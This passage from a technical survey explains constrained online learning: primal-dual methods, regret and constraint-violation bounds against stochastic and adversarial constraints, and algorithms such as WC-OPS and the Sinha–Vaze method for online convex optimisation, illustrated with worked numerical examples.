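The two regrets are small for any reasonable pair of algorithms. For the gradient rule, the squared-distance argument from the stochastic case gives $R^D(\lambda) \le \lambda^2/(2\eta) + \eta T/2$. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$ and $\lambda = 0$, the bound is $\sqrt T/2$, or 50 for 10,000 rounds. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the violation from the left-hand side, so the learner's regret is at most the two players' regrets plus the comparator term.

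If the constraint is stochastic, the comparator term is harmless. The dual player sets the multiplier $\lambda_t$ before the environment draws $g_t$, so $\lambda_t$ cannot depend on that draw. Given the past, the expected value of $\lambda_t g_t(x^*)$ is therefore $\lambda_t \bar g(x^*)$, which is at most zero because the comparator is safe on average. Random variation around this expected value adds at most order $\Lambda\sqrt T$ if the multiplier never exceeds $\Lambda$.

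### How the adversary exploits the price

An adversary can choose $g_t$ after seeing the dual variable rise, which hurts the learner in the two-by-two game from the previous section. The risky row always earns 1 but violates the constraint under column two, while the cautious row always satisfies the constraint but loses 1 under column two.

Let $T = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.01$, and let the primal player choose the risky row whenever $\lambda_t$ is below 1. Nature plays column two for the first 5,000 rounds and column one for the rest. As before, the comparator plays the risky row throughout and earns 10,000.

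The multiplier rises to 1 within 100 rounds. From then until the halfway point, it alternates between 1 and 0.99, and the learner alternates between the rows, so its gains and losses cancel. In the second half, the multiplier returns to 0 within 100 rounds, and the learner earns 1 in every round but one. The learner finishes with a total reward of 5,099 and a regret of 4,901. The table splits this regret into its three parts and compares it with the result for the same columns in alternating order.

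| | Column two first | Columns alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Primal regret | 1 | 0 |
| Dual regret, against $\lambda = 0$ | 25.5 | 50 |
| Comparator term | 4,874.5 | −50 |
| Learner's regret | 4,901 | 0 |

Both players do almost as well as possible in either order. The damage occurs because the comparator violates the constraint when the learner's multiplier is close to 1 and makes up for this when the multiplier is close to 0. Weighted by the multiplier, its slack therefore offsets almost none of its violation. If Nature instead tossed a fair coin for each column, every entry of the comparator term would have mean zero. Since the multiplier never exceeds 1 here, the standard deviation of the sum would be at most 100.

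Using better algorithms for the two players would not help, because the theorem of Mannor and colleagues applies to every learner. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* explains the difference between the stochastic and adversarial settings by the games the players face. They can approach the solution of the average game when the distribution is fixed, because that game is the same in every round, whereas an adversary gives them a different game each round, which they see only once.

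### Why the multiplier has to stay bounded

Everything so far depends on $\lambda_t$ staying moderate. The primal player's payoffs lie between $-\lambda_t$ and $1+\lambda_t$, and its regret grows with this range. If the multiplier never exceeds $\Lambda$, a step size of $1/\sqrt T$ limits the violation to $\Lambda\sqrt T$, and the regret in the stochastic case is also of order $\Lambda\sqrt T$. Without such a cap, the multiplier can rise by $1/\sqrt T$ in every round and reach $\sqrt T$, and the bounds on violation and regret are then of order $T$, which makes them vacuous.

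If the learner knows $\rho$, it can simply cap the multiplier. A capped multiplier stops recording violations once it reaches the cap, so the limit on violation has to come from the central inequality instead. Take the car again, with rewards and ice both following fixed odds. Since no action is worth more than 0.5 at a price of 1, a unit of mean violation buys at most one unit of extra reward. Leaving out random variation, the regret is therefore at least $-V_T$. With a cap of 2, we can set $\lambda = 2$ in the inequality and get

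$$V_T = -V_T + 2V_T \;\le\; R_T + 2V_T \;\le\; \text{order } \sqrt T .$$

The cap must exceed the reward gained per unit of violation, which is at most $1/\rho$. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) explains that $2/\rho$ is a common choice. In a CMDP with $L$ steps, the total reward per episode can reach $L$, so the cap is of order $L/\rho$.

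This argument fails when rewards change, because a learner that adapts to them can beat every fixed action without violating the constraint. A very negative regret can then hide a large violation. *No-Regret is not enough!* constructs an example with three actions and three phases of equal length. Each cell gives the reward, then the constraint value, for $\rho = 0.1$.

| Action | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
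|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0, −0.1 | 0, −0.1 | 0, −0.1 |
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, +1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, +1 |

Suppose the multiplier is capped at 1. The learner plays A in phase 1 and B in phases 2 and 3, while the multiplier is 0 for the first two phases and 1 in the last. The primal player gets $2T/3$ in rewards and loses $T/3$ in penalties for violations, leaving $T/3$. The best fixed action against these multipliers is the safe one, which would give only about $0.03T$. Neither player has any regret, yet the violation is $T/3$. Raising the cap to $1/\rho = 10$ does not rule out linear violation. If the learner mixes B with the safe action in phase 3, both players can still end without regret while the violation is $T/30$.

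Castiglioni and colleagues deal with this by splitting the run into two phases. The learner first plays the Lagrangian game until its violation is roughly as large as the total slack it can count on in the remaining rounds. It then ignores rewards and only reduces violation. It assumes that the slack per round is half of a known lower bound on $\rho$. In the example, this is 0.05, so the learner would switch when the violation reached about $0.016T$, apart from terms of order $\sqrt T$. The remaining rounds then provide about twice the slack it needs. If rewards and constraints are both drawn from fixed distributions, then with high probability the recovery phase never starts. Against an adversary, however, the method depends on a lower bound for $\rho$ that the learner cannot obtain from early rounds.

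### Low regret on every interval

A learner that does not know $\rho$ can instead require both players to have low interval regret. Interval regret is a player's regret over a run of consecutive rounds, measured against the best fixed choice for that run. It must be at most of order $\sqrt T$ on every interval, for payoffs of moderate size. In phase 3 of the example, the safe action beats B by 1.1 per round even at a price of 1, so a primal player with low interval regret has to switch soon after the phase begins, however well the player did before.

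The gradient rule already has this property, provided the multiplier is not too large when the interval starts. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows why the dual player needs it too. The learner spends from budgets that some actions refill, and it has to pause whenever a budget is nearly empty. The multiplier should be high before the last such pause and zero afterwards. Low regret over the whole run doesn't ensure this, because it compares the dual player only with a single multiplier fixed across both stretches.

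Many algorithms for the primal player need a modification. If they multiply an action's probability by a factor below 1 after each bad result, a long bad stretch can shrink the probability so much that it takes very long to recover. Stradi and colleagues add a "fixed share" step, which mixes a $1/T$ share of uniformly random play into every update. With $|A|$ actions, no probability then falls below $1/(T|A|)$, and the penalty for recovering from there is only logarithmic in $T$. With this step they built the first algorithm with low interval regret for adversarial multi-step problems with bandit feedback.

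Low interval regret keeps the multiplier bounded even if the algorithm doesn't cap it. Stradi and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Here is the argument for one constraint and one step per episode.

1. Suppose the multiplier exceeds $112/\rho^2$ at some point. Consider the $n$ rounds leading up to the first such moment, starting from the last time the multiplier rose above $2/\rho$.
2. In each of these rounds, the safest mixture is worth at least $\lambda_t\rho \ge 2$. Since the primal player has low regret on this interval, its own payoffs add up to at least $2n$, minus an error.
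3. Those payoffs consist of rewards, which are at most 1 per round, and of the price part $-\lambda_t g_t(x_t)$. The dual player could have set the multiplier to 0 throughout, so its low regret keeps the sum of the price parts small. The payoffs therefore add up to at most $n$, plus an error.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 imply that $n$ is no larger than the errors. But the multiplier rises by at most $\eta$ per round, so the climb takes more than $56/(\rho^2\eta)$ rounds. For a small enough $\eta$, this is longer than all the errors combined, which is a contradiction.

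If the constraint is stochastic, the safest mixture satisfies it with slack only on average, which adds one more error of the same kind. The square of $\rho$ comes from the dual player's error, which grows with the square of the multiplier at the start of the interval. That multiplier is about $2/\rho$, so the error is of order $1/(\rho^2\eta)$, and the climb has to last longer than that.

For $m$ constraints and $L$ steps, the result is that, with high probability, the multipliers never add up to more than

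$$\Lambda = \frac{112\, m L^2}{\rho^2}.$$

### What it costs not to know ρ

With one constraint, one step and $\rho = 0.5$, $\Lambda$ is 448, while a learner that knows $\rho$ could use a cap of $2/\rho = 4$. In the stochastic case, regret and violation are of order $\Lambda\sqrt T$, so not knowing $\rho$ makes this bound about a hundred times larger.

The proof also requires $\Lambda \le T^{1/4}$, which holds only from about $4\times10^{10}$ episodes when $\Lambda = 448$, and from about $1.6\times10^{16}$ episodes when $\rho = 0.1$. In shorter runs, the algorithm relies on a built-in cap of $T^{1/4}$ on each multiplier, and its bounds for stochastic constraints rise to order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, a bound of order $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order $\sqrt T$.

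The constants are much larger still. The proof sets $\eta$ to $1/\sqrt T$ divided by 84,672 and by further factors for the size of the problem. Even with one state and two actions, the resulting bound on violation stays above the worst possible violation until $T$ exceeds $10^{19}$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run of realistic length. An actual run may still keep the multiplier close to its ideal value, which is 1 for the car.

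Part of the loss is avoidable. For bandit problems without states, *No-Regret is not enough!* proves a bound of $13m/\rho$, which is 26 in the same example. It gets this bound by using a dual step size that depends on the primal player's regret bound. The violation is then of order $m^2\sqrt{KT}/\rho$ for $K$ actions, and the regret in the stochastic case is of order $m^2\sqrt{KT}/\rho^2$.

Yu and colleagues instead change the dual update. In each episode, they multiply $\lambda_t$ by $1 - 1/T$ and subtract a small amount, which offsets the effect of the policy's change from one episode to the next. The multiplier then stays at order $L^2/\rho$, even though the algorithm does not know $\rho$. This result covers adversarial rewards but requires a fixed constraint.

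### Why unsafe rounds can cancel out

The multiplier keeps a running balance, so a learner can hold it steady by alternating between too much risk and too much caution. In the earlier example, the car meets ice on half of its trips. If the primal player drives fast whenever the multiplier is below 1, then in the long run the multiplier hovers around 1 and the car drives fast on 3/8 of its trips. Its average reward is 0.5 and its average constraint value is 0, the same as for the best safe mixture.

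But the car uses a single speed on each trip instead of playing that mixture. The mean constraint value is 0.5 for fast and −0.3 for slow, so the positive violation averages $0.5 \times 3/8$ per trip, or 1,875 over 10,000 trips, while the best safe mixture has none. Strong regret, which ignores surpluses, is just as large, because each slow trip falls short of the comparator by 0.3.

A primal player that moves gradually can have the same problem. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this with a simple game in which one player chooses $x$, the other chooses $y$, and the payoff is $xy$. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, each step rotates the point $(x,y)$ around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$.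 With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. The average of the points over many steps can still be close to the solution, because points on opposite sides cancel out.

This also happens in multi-step problems. In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), the plain primal-dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues could suffer linear strong regret, while a version with a regularised Lagrangian did not. Cancellation occurs only if reward and safety conflict, because otherwise the learner can easily satisfy the constraint. Regularising the dual update alone is not known to be enough, and Yu and colleagues list controlling positive violation as an open problem for their method.

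For language models, the distinction between the average and the last step matters because developers release the model from the end of training. Some of them use multiplier methods to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score under a limit. According to Li and colleagues, the standard method has no guarantee for that last model. In their smallest example, which has two possible answers, the best safe policy gives the more rewarding but harmful one 30% of the time, and the standard updates oscillate without converging to that policy. Their "optimistic" variant corrects each update with a prediction of the next one and does converge, although for a neural network they prove only that it gets close to the optimum, with an error that depends on the quality of the updates. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, with deliberately large step sizes, it scored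 better than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence rates for two other algorithms, in a setting where conversations can continue indefinitely. Li and colleagues' guarantee limits expected harm over a fixed distribution of prompts, so it doesn't cover individual answers or a user who changes the prompts in response to the model.

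## How much reward can still be guaranteed against an adversarial constraint?

Against an adversarial constraint, a learner can earn a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the comparator's reward while keeping its signed violation of order $\sqrt T$. Here $\rho$ is the Slater margin in the worst round. The guarantee holds even if the comparator is the best unconstrained action.

### Mixing the comparator with a safe action

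Let $x^*$ be the comparator and $x^\circ$ an action with a slack of at least $\rho$ in every round. Mix the two in proportions $\rho$ to 1:

$$\tilde x = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,x^* + \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,x^\circ .$$

The constraint value of $x^*$ never exceeds 1, so in every round

$$g_t(\tilde x) \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot(-\rho) \;=\; 0 .$$

The mixture is safe in every round, even if $x^*$ is unsafe in every round. If rewards are nonnegative, the mixture earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of what $x^*$ earns, because the reward from $x^\circ$ is at least zero.

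If the multiplier stays bounded, a primal-dual learner can match the mixture's reward with regret of order $\sqrt T$. In the inequality that sums the two players' regrets, the comparator term for $\tilde x$ is the sum of $\lambda_t g_t(\tilde x)$. None of these products is positive, whatever value the multiplier takes, so the adversary can no longer make this term grow.

| Margin $\rho$ | Guaranteed fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ | Comparator's reward divided by the learner's |
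|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |

The last column is the competitive ratio, which many papers report instead of the fraction.

For the car, $\rho = 0.1$ and the unconstrained comparator earns 1 per trip, so the fraction guarantees only 0.09 per trip, less than the 0.2 the car would earn by always driving slowly. But the proof guarantees more than this, because the mixture also earns reward on its slow trips. Its total is $1/11 + 0.2 \times 10/11 = 0.27$ per trip, as much as the best mixture that is safe in every round.

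The fraction also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In the two-by-two game of Mannor and colleagues, rewards range from −1 to 1, so we have to add 1 to each reward and halve the result before the argument applies. If the comparator earns 1 in every round, it still earns 1 after rescaling, and since $\rho = 1$ the fraction guarantees 0.5, which is a reward of 0 on the original scale.

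If an action can exceed the limit by more than 1, the safe action needs a larger share of the mixture. In an episode of $L$ steps with constraint values of at most 1 per step, the total can reach $L$, and the fraction becomes $\rho/(L+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the slack over the whole episode. For 20 steps and a slack of 2, it is 1/11. S-OPS, the algorithm that keeps every episode safe, uses the same formula to decide how often it can try a promising policy. However, S-OPS has to know a safe policy and choose at random between it and the promising one. Here the mixture appears only in the proof, and the learner need not know $x^\circ$.

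### Why no learner can guarantee more

Because the unconstrained comparator may ignore the constraint, the learner can be limited to a fraction of its reward even without an adversary. In one fixed problem, a risky action always earns 1 with a constraint value of +1, and a safe action always earns 0 with a constraint value of $-\rho$. Without violating the constraint, the learner can play the risky action in at most a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the rounds, so it earns at most that fraction of the comparator's reward.

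A comparator that is safe on average requires a different argument. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* uses two sequences that are identical in the first half. Each cell gives the reward followed by the constraint value, and $\delta$ is a very small positive number.

| Action | First half | Second half, sequence A | Second half, sequence B |
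|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1, +1 | 0, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Safe | 0, $-\rho$ | 0, $-\rho$ | 0, $-\delta\rho$ |

In sequence A, the constraint values of the risky action add up to zero. Always playing it is therefore safe on average and earns $T/2$. The learner earns only from its $N$ risky rounds in the first half. If sequence B follows instead, the second half provides almost no slack, so the learner must already have offset its violations in the first half. This requires $N \le \rho\,(T/2 - N)$, up to small terms, or

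$$N \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac T2 .$$

With 10,000 rounds and $\rho = 0.1$, the learner can play at most about 455 risky rounds. It then earns 455 in sequence A, where the comparator earns 5,000.

This proof relies on the learner not knowing the margin, which is $\rho$ in sequence A but only $\delta\rho$ in sequence B. If the learner knew that the margin would stay at $\rho = 0.1$, it could play about 909 risky rounds in the first half and offset them in the second. These two sequences would then rule out only fractions above $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, or about 0.18.

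### Budgets that end play when spent

Guarantees of this kind first appeared for bandits with knapsacks, a special case in which the learner starts with a budget, each action uses up some of it, and play ends when nothing is left. An example is an advertiser with a fixed sum for a campaign. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) proved that against an adversary, the competitive ratio (the reward of the best fixed mixture of actions divided by the learner's reward) is at least of order $\log T$ on some problems. If the comparator may change its action every round, the ratio is of order $T$.

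Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) introduces the difficulty with a simple example in which every learner has a ratio of at least 5/4. For instance, a learner might have 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000 units, and may spend one unit or none in each round. A unit earns 0.5 in the first half of the rounds and either 1 or nothing in the second half.

If the second half yields no reward, the comparator spends everything in the first half and earns 2,500. If it yields 1 per unit spent, the best fixed mixture spends a unit in half of all rounds and earns $1{,}250 + 2{,}500 = 3{,}750$. A learner that spends 4,000 units in the first half earns 2,000 in the first case and 3,000 in the second, so the ratio of the comparator's reward to the learner's is 5/4 in both. Spending more in the first half raises the ratio when the second half yields 1 per unit, and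 spending less raises it when the second half yields nothing.

The logarithm appears when the budget is small compared with $T$. An algorithm in the textbook randomly guesses the comparator's reward per unit of budget, and it achieves a constant ratio if the guess is close. The true value could lie anywhere in a range that spans about $\log T$ doublings, so the guess is close with probability only about $1/\log T$.

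A constant ratio is possible when the budget grows in proportion to $T$. For a budget of $b$ per round, Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer proved a ratio of $1/b$ in 2022. The mixing argument explains this ratio. Spending nothing leaves a slack of $b$ per round, and spending a full unit exceeds the average budget by $1-b$, so the guaranteed fraction is $b/((1-b)+b) = b$. Castiglioni and colleagues show that this guarantee equals $\rho/(1+\rho)$ once the constraint values are rescaled. In the example above, $b = 1/2$, so the guaranteed fraction is 1/2, but the example rules out only fractions above 4/5.

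In *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks*, Bernasconi and colleagues let some actions refill the budget. If doing nothing restores $r$ units per round, the slack is $b + r$ and the guaranteed fraction of reward rises to $(b+r)/(1+r)$. For $b = r = 0.1$, this is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

Budgets are easier to handle than general constraints because the learner knows the margin $b$ from the start, whereas a general constraint may have an unknown margin. Spending nothing also helps every budget at once, while an action that helps with one general constraint may violate another.

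### One algorithm for both cases

A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has to perform well without knowing whether it faces a fixed distribution or an adversary. In bandit problems without constraints, the term usually refers to logarithmic regret in the stochastic case and $\sqrt T$ regret in the adversarial case. With constraints, the term means regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the constraint is stochastic, $\alpha$-regret of order $\sqrt T$ if it is adversarial, and violation of order $\sqrt T$ in both cases.

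Castiglioni and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for general constraints, the two-phase method from the previous section. The learner can ignore rewards in the second phase because it has already earned enough extra reward in the first. Suppose 1,000 rounds remain and the learner assumes a slack of 0.05 per round, so it switches when the violation reaches about 50. The multiplier is capped at $1/0.05 = 20$, so the dual player could have imposed a penalty of 20 per unit of violation, or 1,000 in total. The primal player did about as well as the mixture despite penalties of this size, so its rewards exceeded the mixture's by about 1,000. No action could earn more than that in the remaining rounds.

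In the stochastic case, about $\sqrt T$ rounds are enough to estimate $\rho$. If $\rho$ is below roughly $T^{-1/4}$, the bounds on regret and violation rise to order $T^{3/4}$. In the adversarial case, the method needs a known lower bound on $\rho$. The players with low interval regret in *No-Regret is not enough!* don't need one, and their $\alpha$-regret is of order $m^2\sqrt{KT}/\rho^2$ for $m$ constraints and $K$ actions.

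The multipliers are harder to keep bounded when there are several constraints, because slack on one can offset a violation of another. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two constraints. Suppose both multipliers are 20, and a safe action earns a reward of 1 with a slack of $\rho = 0.1$ on each constraint. Its value, counting the multiplier terms, is $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. Another action also earns 1, but exceeds the first limit by 0.2 and has a slack of 1 on the second, so it has a value of $1 - 4 + 20 = 17$. The learner therefore keeps violating the first constraint even though that constraint's multiplier is already high.

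This cannot go on for long if the dual player uses the gradient rule. Each round with the second action lowers the second multiplier by five times as much as it raises the first. If the values stay the same, the learner switches to the safe action once the multipliers reach 22.5 and 7.5. The general proof allows changing values and uses the gradient rule's low interval regret to show that the sum of the multipliers never exceeds a constant times $M/\rho$, where $M$ is the number of constraints, including budgets.

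Chiefari and colleagues study a problem in which the learner sees the current reward and constraint functions before it acts, as a firm does when it decides whether to accept an order. In each round, their algorithm picks the action with the highest Lagrangian value at the current multipliers. The learner therefore earns $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the comparator's reward, even if the comparator changes its action in every round. The algorithm never exceeds a budget, violates the other constraints by order $\sqrt T$, and does not need to know $\rho$.

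### Estimating a moving constraint without multipliers

In *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods*, Bernasconi and colleagues return to the optimistic feasible set but change how the learner estimates the constraint. After taking action $a$, it updates its estimate $\hat g(a)$:

$$\hat g(a) \;\leftarrow\; \hat g(a) + \eta\,\bigl(g_t(a) - \hat g(a)\bigr).$$

Setting $\eta = 1/n(a)$, where $n(a)$ is the number of times the learner has taken action $a$, gives the ordinary average. This works in the stochastic case but reacts too slowly against an adversary. Suppose a risky action always earns 1 and has a value of +1, while a safe action earns 0 and has a value of −1 for the first 5,000 rounds and −0.1 for the next 5,000. If we ignore the widths, the learner plays each action half of the time in the first 5,000 rounds and has no violation. Over the next 5,000, the average for the safe action rises from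 −1 to only about −0.51, so the learner still plays the risky action in at least a third of the rounds, although the constraint now allows only 1/11. It ends with a violation of about 1,750, and in longer runs the violation grows in proportion to $T$.

A constant rate such as $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$ would follow the change but is wasteful in the stochastic case. The estimate then depends on fewer observations, so the confidence widths have to shrink more slowly, and the bound on violation rises to order $T^{3/4}$. Bernasconi and colleagues let the rate depend on the violation so far:

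$$\eta = \frac{1+\Gamma_t}{n(a)} .$$

The term $\Gamma_t$ is zero while the violation is below a threshold of order $\sqrt{Kt}$. Above the threshold, $\Gamma_t$ equals the excess, capped at the threshold's value. Recent observations therefore gain weight only once the violation exceeds the threshold.

To see why this limits violation, rearrange the update:

$$g_t(a) - \hat g(a) = \frac{\text{new estimate} - \text{old estimate}}{\eta}.$$

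The left-hand side is how much worse the action turned out than estimated. Since the learner picks only mixtures whose estimated value is at most one width, its violation consists of these errors, the widths and some random variation. The estimates stay between −1 and 1, so over a period in which $\eta$ does not increase, the errors for one action add up to at most $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the value at the end of the period. With ordinary averages this bound is $2n(a)$, which can be linear in $T$. With $\Gamma_t$ at its maximum, the sum over all actions is of order $\sqrt{t/K}$, so the violation stops growing soon after it passes the threshold.

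The proof of the fraction relies on each estimate being a weighted average of values that occurred. These values were at most $-\rho$ for the safe action and at most 1 for any other action. As long as no weight is negative, the mixture $\tilde x$ therefore passes the test in every round, and the learner's regret against it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. For an action the learner has rarely taken, the formula for $\eta$ can exceed 1 and produce negative weights, so an implementation should cap $\eta$ at 1.

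If the constraint is stochastic, the violation stays below the threshold with high probability, so $\Gamma_t$ remains zero and the method reduces to the ordinary optimistic one, with the same guarantees. Unlike the regret bound in *No-Regret is not enough!*, this method's regret bound does not depend on the number of constraints $m$ or on $\rho$. Its violation bound grows with $\sqrt{\log m}$ instead of $m^2$.

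But the threshold is high, because its formula contains a constant of 21 and a logarithm. In the example where the safe action loses most of its slack, the violation would reach the threshold only in runs of roughly a million rounds. In shorter runs, the learner would behave as if it used ordinary averages.

### WC-OPS: weighted estimates in multi-step problems

WC-OPS (Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search) extends this method to CMDPs with unknown transitions and bandit feedback. Stradi and colleagues describe it in the July 2026 version of *Beyond Slater's Condition*. The learner keeps an estimate for every state-action pair and updates it at the rate

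$$\beta_t(x,a) = \frac{1+\Gamma_t}{N_t(x,a)},$$

where $N_t(x,a)$ counts the episodes in which it has visited the pair. An observation from episode $\tau$ then has the weight

$$w_t(\tau) = \beta_\tau(x,a) \prod_{h>\tau} \bigl(1-\beta_h(x,a)\bigr),$$

with the product taken over later visits to the same pair. Here are the weights after four visits, with an artificially small $\Gamma_t$ for illustration:

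| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma_t = 0$ throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $\Gamma_t = 1$ from visit 3 on | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Otherwise, WC-OPS works like SV-OPS, so the rewards may be adversarial.

Stradi and colleagues compare their bounds with those of PDB-PS, an earlier primal-dual method for the same problem. The numbers in brackets are for a million episodes and $\rho = 0.1$, and they leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

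| | PDB-PS | WC-OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic constraint: regret | smaller of $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ and $T^{3/4}$ (32,000) | $\sqrt T$ (1,000) |
| Stochastic constraint: signed violation | smaller of $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ and $T^{3/4}$ (32,000) | $\sqrt T$ (1,000) |
| Stochastic constraint: positive violation | no bound | $\sqrt T$ (1,000) |
| Adversarial constraint: $\alpha$-regret | $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ (100,000) | $\sqrt T$ (1,000) |
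| Adversarial constraint: signed violation | $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ (100,000) | $\sqrt T$ (1,000) |

The $\alpha$-regret row uses different benchmarks for WC-OPS and PDB-PS. WC-OPS is compared with a fraction of the unconstrained optimum, and PDB-PS with a fraction of the constrained optimum, which can be much lower. But WC-OPS also needs the stricter margin from the first section, a slack of $\rho$ at every state and action that the safe policy visits. Over $L$ steps this adds up to $L\rho$, so the fraction is $L\rho/(L+L\rho) = \rho/(1+\rho)$.

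The stricter margin is necessary for this proof because the learner's estimates can combine costs from different episodes. Suppose a policy takes two steps, with costs of +0.5 and −1 in odd episodes and −1 and +0.5 in even ones, so the total is always −0.5. If the learner estimates the first step's cost mainly from odd episodes and the second's mainly from even ones, the estimates add up to nearly +1, and the learner may rule out a policy that was safe in every episode. Slack at each step prevents any such combination from looking unsafe.

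Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS on small synthetic problems, with about ten runs per experiment, 95% confidence intervals and $\delta = 0.01$. With stochastic rewards and constraints, WC-OPS had similar regret to OptCMDP, the linear-programming method of Efroni and colleagues, and lower regret than their primal-dual method. Its constraint violation was clearly lower than that of either method in one experiment and similar in another. With adversarial rewards, WC-OPS had lower regret than OptCMDP and similar violation.

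In the fully adversarial experiments, a gradient algorithm changed rewards and costs in response to the learner's policy. The only competitor was a greedy method that plans with plain averages and has no guarantee. WC-OPS had much lower $\alpha$-regret than this method but about the same violation. This is weak evidence for the weighted estimates, which are meant to limit violation, and a comparison with PDB-PS would have been more informative. With the constants from the theorem, $\Gamma_t$ stays at zero for at least 76,000 episodes even in a problem with one state and three actions, so a shorter run with these constants would test only ordinary averages.

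### How much the guarantee is worth

A small margin lowers the guaranteed fraction and increases the number of rounds before the bound becomes informative. A learner that earns nothing has an $\alpha$-regret of at most $\alpha T$, so a bound above this is uninformative. For two actions and a failure probability of 1%, the bound of Bernasconi and colleagues is about $14\sqrt T$. It falls below $\alpha T$ after about 770 rounds if $\rho = 1$, after 23,000 if $\rho = 0.1$, and after 2 million if $\rho = 0.01$.

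A single round can also remove the reward guarantee. If a storm makes even slow driving just reach the risk limit on one trip, with a constraint value of 0, then $\rho$ is zero for the whole run and the car has no guaranteed reward. The methods with weighted estimates still bound the violation, because that bound does not depend on $\rho$.

These theorems give no intermediate guarantee for environments between the stochastic and the adversarial. As long as ice follows fixed odds, the car's average reward approaches 0.5 per trip, the reward of the best safe mixture. If an adversary decides whether there is ice on even one trip, the stochastic theorem no longer applies, and only the adversarial guarantee of 0.27 per trip remains. Yet one odd trip among a million should hardly affect what the algorithm earns. Chiefari and colleagues leave open whether bounded change allows better guarantees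 in their setting. For other settings, existing bounds worsen gradually with the corruption $C$, the total distance of the constraint's means from one fixed constraint.

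## What if the learner is compared only with actions that are safe in every round?

If the comparator must satisfy the constraint in every round, a learner can keep its regret at order $\sqrt T$ and its positive violation at order $\sqrt T\log T$ against any adversary. This guarantee requires no Slater margin, and the regret is measured against the comparator's full reward rather than a fraction of it. But the comparator may earn much less than the best action that is safe on average.

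### What the stricter comparator changes

An adversary breaks primal-dual methods by making the comparator term, the sum of $\lambda_t g_t(x^*)$ over all rounds, large and positive. If $g_t(x^*) \le 0$ in every round, the adversary cannot do this, because the sum is never positive, whatever values the multipliers $\lambda_t \ge 0$ take.

A comparator that must be safe in every round can earn far less than one that must be safe only on average. Suppose a car makes 10,000 trips, and the constraint value must not exceed 0. A slow trip earns 0 and has a constraint value of 0. A fast trip earns 1 and has a value of −0.01, except on one icy trip, where its value is +0.5. Always driving fast earns 10,000 and is safe on average, since the values add up to about −99.5. But any mixture that includes driving fast exceeds the limit on the icy trip, so the comparator that is safe in every round always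 drives slowly and earns 0, and a car that never drives fast has no regret against it.

There may also be no action to compare the learner with, because every action may exceed the limit in at least one round. A regret bound against always-safe actions is then vacuous. The papers below therefore assume that at least one action stays safe in all rounds, which Aggarwal calls common feasibility. This assumption is weaker than Slater's condition because the action may be exactly at the limit.

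### Online convex optimisation with adversarial constraints

Most results for this comparator come from online convex optimisation. In round $t$, the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a convex set $\mathcal X$, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set could be a range of speeds, or all mixtures of a finite list of actions. The adversary then reveals a loss function $\ell_t$ and a constraint function $g_t$. Both are convex, meaning that between any two points on the function's graph, the graph never rises above the line segment joining them. Regret is now the learner's total loss minus the comparator's.

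We measure the size of the problem by the dimension $d$ (the number of coordinates of $x$), the diameter $D$ (the largest distance between two points of $\mathcal X$), and the steepest slope $G$ of any loss or constraint function. No action can violate the constraint by more than $GD$ in one round, because the constraint function is at most zero at the comparator, which is at most a distance $D$ away.

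Without a Slater margin, the best violation bound known alongside $\sqrt T$ regret was for years of order $T^{3/4}$. In 2024, *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, by Sinha and Vaze, lowered it to $\sqrt T\log T$ with a simple method. To keep the formulas short, we measure losses and constraint values in units of $2GD$, so the violation in one round is at most 1/2. In round $t$, the learner does the following.

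1. It plays $x_t$ and adds the violation, if any, to a running total: $Q_t = Q_{t-1} + \max\{0, g_t(x_t)\}$.
2. It computes a weight that grows exponentially with this total, $w_t = c\,e^{cQ_t}$ with $c = 1/(2\sqrt T)$.
3. It adds a penalty to the loss, which gives the function $\ell_t(x) + w_t \max\{0, g_t(x)\}$.
4. It moves a step in the direction in which this function falls fastest, and returns to the nearest point of $\mathcal X$ if the step has left the set. Steps become shorter as the slopes encountered so far add up.

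The learner needs only the value of $g_t$ and the slopes of both functions at the point it played. It never has to solve an optimisation problem over the constraints, which several earlier methods did in every round.

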